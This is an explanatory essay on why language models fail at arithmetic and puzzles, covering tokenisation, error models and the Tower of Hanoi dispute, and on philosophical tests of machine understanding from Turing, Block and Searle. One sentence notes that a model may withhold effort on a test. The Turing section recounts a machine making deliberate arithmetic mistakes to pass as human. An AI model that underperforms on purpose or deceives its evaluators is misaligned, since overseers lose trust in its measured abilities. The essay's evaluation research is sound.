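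Bie and colleagues found traces of this grouping in the errors. GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end. Many of the wrong sums were also misaligned, as if someone had written one number too far to the left before adding. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, as did GPT-4o. Gemini and Gemma, which take digits one at a time, usually shifted it by one.

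According to Bie and colleagues, Singh and Strouse had already shown that GPT-4 becomes more accurate when separators make it group digits from the right. But grouping can't be the underlying cause of the errors, since the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall. Grouping has a clearer effect on which mistakes a model makes than on how many it makes.

### A network that failed to learn multiplication, and one that succeeded

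In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to multiply four-digit numbers, then examined their internal workings to see what each had learned. The networks had two layers, each with four attention heads, which are the parts that fetch information from earlier tokens. They learned from 80,800 examples, with one digit per token. The researchers wrote every number with the units digit first, so the networks never had to begin with the leading digit.

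Ordinary training, on questions and answers alone, still failed. The network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit, and it also learned the two ends of the answer fastest.

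Bai and colleagues tested what the network was using by changing one digit of a question at a time and measuring how much each digit of the answer responded. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to digits they depend on.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the failed network lacked the long-range connections it needed and had settled into a state that no small adjustment of its weights could improve. This could happen because a partial solution barely improves the network's predictions. A network that had learned three of the four products in the thousands column could add 48 + 6 + 7 to get 61, but without the remaining 4 × 5 and the carry, it could predict very little about the digit to write.

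The successful network had the same two layers and the same examples, but its training started with worked solutions. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48, then 360, then their total, 408. At every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, so the network had to do more of the calculation internally, until only the question and the answer remained. By the end, it got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

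Its method was recognisable as multiplication:

1. In the first layer, each attention head looked at just two digits at a time, one from each number, and the network stored information about their product at that position.
2. When the network was about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer looked back at the positions that held the products for that column.
3. The network combined these into a running total, the column's products plus the carry, from which both the digit and the next carry follow.

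The running total was much easier to recover from the successful network's internal activity than from the failed one's. Bai and colleagues then tested whether it was what the failed network lacked. They trained a new two-layer network without any worked solutions, but added a second penalty for failing to predict the running total at each digit:

total penalty = penalty for wrong digits + λ × (average squared error in the running totals)

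Here λ sets the weight of the second part. The new network reached 99% accuracy.

Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, and the ordinary network failed because its training never led it to the method. The fix is of limited use because the researchers had to know the algorithm to say what the network should keep track of.

Experiments with other small models show how much accuracy depends on the steps included in training. In one experiment, from *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only a minority of the training examples, such as 10% or 25%, showed the full working of a multiplication. After this training, the model's most likely answers were almost always wrong, but reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from about 0 to 100%. In some runs, before reinforcement learning, answers sampled at random from the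 model were right about as often as worked examples occurred in the training data. The model could evidently multiply when it wrote out the steps, and reinforcement learning made it write them out every time.

Writing out intermediate steps helps much less when the steps are badly chosen. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, taught a small model to list the partial products of a multiplication and then add them all at once. The model got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but it failed at adding up to nine numbers in one step. It also did badly at dividing by a single digit when the steps required guessing large multiples. When Kasliwal replaced the guesses with ordinary long division, one digit at a time, accuracy rose from 4% to 86.7%. The model got nothing right on four-digit numbers, which were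 longer than any in its training.

### What the wrong digits look like

Apart from misalignment, the most common fault that Bie and colleagues found when larger models added numbers was a mistake at a borderline carry. The models confuse a column that adds up to 9, which carries nothing, with one that adds up to 10, which carries 1. For example, they might give 29 as the sum of 11 and 19. Misalignment and borderline carries together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

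*The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes borderline slips to noise inside the network. To decide whether to carry into the thousands in 4,738 + 2,261, one can add up the columns to the right as 9/10 + 9/100 + 9/1,000, which is 0.999. The carry is the whole-number part of this total, which is 0. For 4,738 + 2,262, the total is exactly 1, so the carry is 1. If the network represents this total only approximately, a little noise will push 0.999 up to 1 but will hardly ever do the same to 0.5. Consistent with this account, off-by-one errors cluster where the total is close to a whole number.

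Multiplication errors look different, at least in small models. In October 2026, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications. These included every pair of one- or two-digit numbers and random samples of longer pairs, up to three digits by four. The models could write at most ten tokens, so they had to answer without written reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It wrote a wrong tens digit 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even. Chance would give 44.4%, because if the right digit is 7, for example, four of the nine possible wrong digits are odd. The model's preference for some digits doesn't explain the result, since a baseline that accounts for it gives about the same figure as chance.

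Guessing does not easily explain this pattern. Whether the tens digit of 4,738 × 6,215 is odd depends on whether 8×1 + 3×5 plus the carry of 4 is odd, so a model that gets the parity right but the digit wrong has done part of the calculation. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were instead off by one (64% and 85% respectively), which looks more like trouble with carries.

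The same researchers applied the noise account of addition to errors in multiplication, but it fit worse than a flat line. They think the many overlapping products in each column may hide the effect of any single carry.

The parity effect may be a feature of Qwen models more than of language models in general. It was much weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model got more products right. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 showed no effect, with 45.2% and 44.0%. But both were so inaccurate that they may have been close to guessing on the longer problems.

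### No method, familiar text or small errors?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for mistakes like these.

Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models had not learned an algorithm. They represented each multiplication as a network of small calculations that feed into one another, and found that accuracy fell rapidly as this network grew. As Kasliwal summarises their view, a model matches fragments of calculations it has seen and joins them together, which works only while the problem is small. The models that failed in the experiments by Bai and colleagues fit this view well, as does Kasliwal's own model, which went from high accuracy on familiar lengths to zero on four-digit numbers.

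McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that models' answers are biased towards common text, which they illustrated with ciphers and temperature conversions. As further evidence, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models were more accurate on numbers that occur often in text, and that GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321 although it was poor at large numbers in general. When McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, the bias was weaker but still present.

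The remaining explanation is that the model follows a sound procedure but makes small errors in carrying it out. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole calculation right about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it gets the whole calculation right about 95% of the time. A small improvement in reliability at each step could therefore look as if the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

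Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea but found that the simple product didn't fit their data well. They assume that attention is always slightly off target, that the resulting errors build up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

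Here c is the length of the task, r is a small noise rate, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, a standard function in probability theory, and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With an invented noise rate of 0.0004, the predictions differ from those of independent mistakes in an important way:

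| Length of the task | Independent, 99% per step | Independent, 99.9% per step | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 63% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 22% |

When errors build up, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. This could look as if the model has reached the limit of its understanding.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with written reasoning. The formula fitted nearly every case, including multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, a task that Dziri and colleagues had also studied. In some tasks the prompt spelled out the algorithm, and accuracy still declined along the same kind of curve, so ignorance of the method can't explain the decline in those tasks.

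The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods. When they made it split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted. So without such instructions, a model is not always well described as following a single sound procedure.

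A good fit is also only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines, and the researchers got comparably good fits from a different assumption about how errors add up. Their better evidence comes from a more direct test, in which they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial. For example, 4,738 would become 4x³ + 7x² + 3x + 8, which labels each digit with its place. Flash multiplied more accurately with this prompt than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain one. We would expect this if Flash had been losing track of which digits to attend to, but the prompt also supplied a clear method, which might also explain the improvement.

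Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these carries a model handled correctly before its first slip. The results were largely consistent with an independent chance p of a slip at each carry, so that a sum with n borderline carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. This needn't conflict with Raju and Netrapalli's finding, because sums with 15 borderline carries are all of similar length, and p could be higher in longer sums.

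The three explanations predict different things:

| Observation | No algorithm | Pull of common text | Small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers longer than those in training | Sudden collapse | Decline as the numbers become rarer | Smooth decline |
| Familiar and unfamiliar numbers of equal length | Better if the model has seen similar calculations | Better on the familiar numbers | No difference |
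| Position of the wrong digits | Where many products must combine | Where a more common number differs from the answer | At borderline carries and other delicate steps |

The position of leading models' mistakes in addition suggests that they come from small errors in calculation. Many were in sums with a borderline carry, which were no rarer in text than other sums because the numbers were random. In small models that multiply without written steps, the missing middle digits are evidence that the models learned no algorithm, although Qwen's parity pattern shows that a model can do a partial calculation that gets some properties of a digit right.

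A model's bias toward common text explains less of this, but it may still add to the noise. All three of Raju and Netrapalli's models did worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, even though the rules for binary are simpler. This result fits both explanations, because binary sums are much rarer in ordinary text and are also long strings of just two symbols, in which attention could easily go to the wrong place. A cleaner test would compare decimal sums with the same length and the same number of borderline carries, half using numbers that are common in text and half using rare ones.

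## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

A leading model that gets a 50-digit sum wrong because of one borderline carry can probably still add. Psychologists and linguists have long faced the same problem when testing adults, infants and chimpanzees, whose mistakes don't always mean they lack the ability being tested. They usually look for something that might be interfering with performance, remove it, and test again.

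### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident but knows how to conjugate "swim". Readers also stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", because they run out of working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

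A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a nervous student can fail despite knowing it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use these two cases to complain that researchers who study language models look hard for success without competence but almost never for failure despite competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so they don't have to decide whether a model "knows" anything.

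Firestone gives two examples of researchers removing an obstacle that might have hidden an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised, so they did understand that unsupported objects fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, though a better test might still prove otherwise.

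In a similar case, image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. There were only two possible answers, and the pictures did not favour people in any obvious way. On one such problem, people needed six examples to learn the task, while the best network was still close to chance after a million.

### Obstacles that models face

Millière and Rathkopf use the term anthropocentric bias for judging models by human standards without a good reason to apply those standards. One form is to dismiss a success because the model got there in an unhuman way. If a network has learned a general method of addition, it can add, even if no person would do it like that. The other form is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing. They list three kinds of outside factor that can cause a failure instead:

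- **Extra demands of the task.** A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned English grammar may ask it which of two sentences is better. The model then has to judge sentences and report the verdict, which is more than following the grammar.
- **Too little computation.** An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal calculations as often as the researcher allows. One WinoGrande question is about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks".
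- **Interference.** Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2, first memorise examples and later form a general method. For a while the memorised answers disrupt the method, so the network gets new sums wrong even though it already contains a way to solve them.

A factor of this kind must lower the score and must be separate from the ability the test is supposed to measure. Most of the arguments are about the second condition.

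### Asking a model, and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured how much the first kind of obstacle matters. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can test its grammar by comparing the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if the correct sentence is more probable. Researchers can also show the model both sentences and ask which is better English.

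Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with asking questions on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The tasks tested grammar, predicting the last word of a sentence, and choosing a plausible ending, such as whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview". Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers to questions also agreed less with the direct measurements as the task and the wording moved further from plain prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

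The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". People can recover from a slip if they have more time, but a model's probabilities are fixed by its weights and the text it is given, so on his view more time doesn't help it. This was a reasonable description of models that answer at once, but it doesn't fit reasoning models, which do much better at long multiplication when they can write out their working.

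Hu and Levy's result has limits too, because they tested old models, several of them tiny, and gave them no worked examples. What counts as a failure also depends on why someone is testing the model. A linguist may care about what the probabilities reveal, but a person who wants a sentence checked needs the model to give the right verdict.

### Equal preparation, and help that misleads

Comparisons between people and language models are unfair if only the people get help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did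 as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models the task, but the training could have taught the people too. The comparison is fair either way, although it doesn't measure how well the models or the people would do without preparation.

Help can also push a model towards the right answer for the wrong reason. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a clear case in the false-belief test, which psychologists use to study whether children can track what other people believe. In the classic version, Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to the green one while he is out. Children pass if they expect him to look in the blue cupboard.

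The researchers tested 17 open models on 192 versions of such stories. In half of them, the character was away when the object moved, and so had a false belief about its location. In the other half, the character watched it move. The final sentence was either "X goes to get the book from the ..." or "X thinks the book is in the ...", and the model's answer was the location to which it gave the higher probability. The table shows three sizes of the OLMo 2 model after its initial training to predict text. The last two columns average the false-belief and true-belief scores, each based on 48 stories.

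| Model size (parameters) | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" | Both, "goes" | Both, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 52% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 72% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 79% | 67% |

Using "thinks" in the question raises the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% to 94% on the false-belief stories, but lowers it from 90% to 19% on the true-belief stories. Its overall accuracy falls, so the gain on false-belief stories doesn't show that the word removed an obstacle by making the question clearer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often means that it isn't, because otherwise "knows" would be more natural. So "thinks" acts partly as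 a hint that the belief is false. It affects people in a similar way, though the gap between the two kinds of story is much larger in models.

The researchers don't conclude from this that the models have no ability to track beliefs. But it does mean that a higher score after some help isn't enough to show a hidden ability. The test also needs questions on which the same help would lead to the wrong answer if it were only a hint.

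### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about a failure began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
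- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones.

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple strategy. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number.

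Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

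Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. The clearest error Lawsen identified was in River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had received zeros on puzzles that could not be solved. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. They point out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

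Lawsen's other main argument was that the models ran out of room, or stopped because they expected to. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A move takes about ten tokens to write, and the limit was 64,000:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
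| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The limit therefore explains failures at 13 disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that they stopped early to save space. That doesn't fit the errors very well. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40, and stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished but wouldn't cause a model to put a large disk on a small one.

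The failures don't seem to come only from ordinary slips that are equally likely at every move. If they did, a model that typically slips by move 40 would get through the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about 58% of the time, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten, so the number of disks seems to matter as well as the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but not the small internal errors that Raju and Netrapalli blame for mistakes in arithmetic.

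The length of the answer was evidently not the main problem, because models still failed when other researchers kept each answer short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still broke down at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result, which didn't delay the collapse either.

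The results for River Crossing were different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time, so nobody is ever away from their own agent. The whole solution repeats this routine for 197 crossings. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed and the solver has to search. But it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version that most of the models in the Apple study had failed.

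Stronger models have also done well on Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at it, working through which blocks are in the way of others. Its written reasoning gets longer in proportion to the length of the plan, and it still performs as well when the researchers disguise the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, and most of the excuses offered for the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi didn't hold up when tested. But newer models solved some of the same puzzles, so it was wrong to treat those failures as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. The study also lacks a human comparison. Few people could type out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without touching a disk or drawing the pegs, and nobody would infer that those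 who failed can't reason. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) calls this habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

### Can every failure be excused?

A sceptic may feel that this makes the models' defenders impossible to refute. Whenever a model fails, they can blame the wording, the tokens or the lack of time, just as critics can always find some flaw in a test that a model has passed. This would be a fair objection if excuses couldn't be tested, but they can. An excuse should meet three conditions:

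1. It names a particular obstacle. "The prompt was bad" doesn't count, but "the answer was too long to write" does.
2. Someone can remove the obstacle without giving away the answer.
3. It predicts in advance which questions the model will then get right, and which it will still get wrong.

Lawsen's argument about output limits met all three, which is why the later experiments could count against it.

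The same conditions help with a dispute about analogies. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at such problems when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models can identify the analogy but are bad at counting along an unfamiliar list. Millière and Rathkopf note that people have to count too, but can look back at the list.

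One test would be to print a number beside each letter, which would make counting easy without revealing that the rule is "move the last letter two places". If Webb and colleagues are right, scores on these problems should then recover. The shuffling should hardly have affected problems that don't depend on alphabetical order, such as writing the letters backwards. If the models did badly on those too, trouble with counting would be a poor explanation for their failures.

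Some excuses for a model's failure look weak once we spell out what they predict. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a false-belief story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still expected her to believe the label. A defender might reply that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. If that explains the failure, the model should also be unable to say whether people can see what is inside one, but it should do fine if the bag is opaque and the character filled it herself. If a model explains transparency correctly and fails both stories, the excuse doesn't explain its failures.

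A model may also withhold effort, and then its score is a poor guide to what it can do.

Ruling out one excuse for a failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because there may be another obstacle that nobody has thought of. But each excuse ruled out makes it more likely that the ability is missing, as with Nim Chimpsky, and at some point it is reasonable to stop looking for other obstacles.

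### When help changes the test

A model that fails a test will often pass if it is allowed to write out its steps, use a calculator or run a program. This help spoils the test if it does the work the test is supposed to measure. Otherwise, it only removes an obstacle.

| Ability in question | The model writes out its own steps | The model uses a calculator or program |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying without any working | Changes the ability | Changes the ability |
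| Knowing a method for long multiplication | Removes an obstacle | Changes the ability |
| Working out which calculation a word problem needs | Removes an obstacle | Removes an obstacle |
| Carrying out a long procedure reliably | Removes an obstacle | Changes the ability |
| Getting a puzzle solved by any means | Removes an obstacle | Removes an obstacle |

It is fair to let a model write out its steps, just as it is fair to let a student do long multiplication on paper, because the model still has to do each step itself. But if the researcher supplies the steps, the model no longer has to find a plan, and the test measures only whether it can follow one. Such a test can still help explain a failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write the new position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a model that picks the wrong move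 from one that loses track of the pieces.

Allowing tools makes it less clear what is being tested. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the philosophical view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to test a model with a notebook and a calculator, which is also closer to what most people now use. But the score then measures the whole system. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow tools for this reason. They compared them to software in an examination on integration, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

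Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Lawsen took this as proof that their reasoning was intact. The programs show that the models could produce the right algorithm, so their earlier failures weren't due to lacking a strategy. But Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model could have remembered the solution. The request also didn't test whether the models could carry out the moves, which is where they had been going wrong. Asking for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules would be more informative, because a model couldn't recall the solution and still wouldn't have to write out thousands of moves.

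## Can behaviour alone show understanding, or must one look inside the model?

A puzzle with new rules can show that a model only remembers solutions. But philosophers disagree about whether two systems could give equally good answers to every possible question while one understood its answers and the other understood nothing. If this is possible, no conversation could show which system understands, and researchers would have to look at how each one produces its answers. They have done this for some simple tasks, including adding two numbers.

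### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often guesses wrong.

Turing's main argument is that we already judge people by their behaviour. If the only way to be sure a machine thinks were to be that machine, nobody could be sure that other people think either, yet we politely assume that they do. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agrees that in practice we all use some form of Turing's test.

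Turing had demanding conversations in mind. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet questions that a recording of the poet's sonnet could not answer. The examiner asks why "a summer's day" couldn't be "a spring day", and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, but the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

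Most people who use chatbots don't examine them like this. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and suggests that models pass the first more easily. He defends Turing by arguing that whether people treat a model as intelligent matters more than whether it really is. That may be true of chatbots' social effects, but someone who relies on a model's answers also needs to know when those answers will be wrong.

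Even a wrong answer can be hard to interpret. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds gets the reply 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. An interrogator couldn't tell from this one reply whether the mistake was deliberate, a slip, or the result of a faulty method.

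### "In any falsifiable sense"

Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, applies Turing's reasoning to language models. He argues that concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalisation, and that a suitable network can learn them from any input, including text. He proposes to retire the idea of fake understanding, since nobody can say how to distinguish it from the real kind, and concludes that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

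One of his examples resembles a Winograd schema. He told LaMDA, a Google chatbot, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA correctly took "it" to be the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA chose the violin. But bottles and violins break far more often than bowling balls, so a simple association between words would give the same answers. Levesque's rules for Winograd schemas were meant to exclude this kind of cue.

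The argument is right about the claim that a system would pass every possible test and still not understand, because no evidence could count against that claim. But many other claims of fake understanding are easy to test. Elazar and colleagues tested one by deleting the nouns from Winograd schemas. Claims about what happens inside a model are also falsifiable, since researchers can examine its internals.

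Agüera y Arcas later compared intelligence to an artificial kidney. A patient doesn't care what the device is made of, as long as it does what a kidney does. That seems right, but the patient also cares whether it will keep working during a fever or after a heavy meal. If nobody has tested it in those conditions, an engineer's account of how it works is the best evidence available.

### Block's table of every conversation

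In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, and stores the list in a machine. It then works as follows:

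1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The interrogator replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far.
4. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block argues that the machine could respond sensibly to anything, yet has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. If both claims are true, the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies matters. He compares the machine to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

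Block accepts that a mind unlike ours could be intelligent. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing replies. He admits that he can't say exactly what the lookup machine lacks.

The strongest reply is that the machine could not exist. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. The observable universe is commonly estimated to contain only about 10^80 atoms.

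Block answers that a definition must hold in every possible case, so even an imaginary counterexample refutes the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. A defender could add that an intelligent system must also work without an impossibly large memory. But that condition concerns what happens inside the system, so a defender who added it would concede Block's main point.

This works as an argument about definitions. But someone testing a real model wants to find the most likely explanation of its answers, and can ignore explanations that no physical machine could carry out. For example, there are about 8 × 10^17 ways to pair two nine-digit numbers, and storing all the products would take about 6 × 10^18 bytes, about three million times the size of a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each. So a model that reliably multiplies random nine-digit numbers without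 a calculator can't be looking up whole products.

This rules out a complete table, but not a smaller table combined with shortcuts. Block suggests a hybrid of stored conversations and tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Many people ramble or stop paying attention during a long test, so a machine that only had to match them might need far less storage.

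### Searle's room and the octopus

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) presents the best-known argument against Turing's view. In its thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to match the symbols and copy out others in reply. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker.

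Searle argues that the man in the Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running the right program can't be enough for understanding, because rules about the shapes of symbols never supply their meaning.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand a word of Chinese. But this may show only that the man can't report on what the memorised system does. Our intuition may also depend on picturing someone shuffling a few cards, but a book that could answer any question in Chinese would be far more complicated.

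Whether or not Searle is right, his argument is of little use for judging a particular model. It applies equally to a lookup table and to a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain in full detail, so nothing researchers found inside a model could change his verdict. It also gives no way to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

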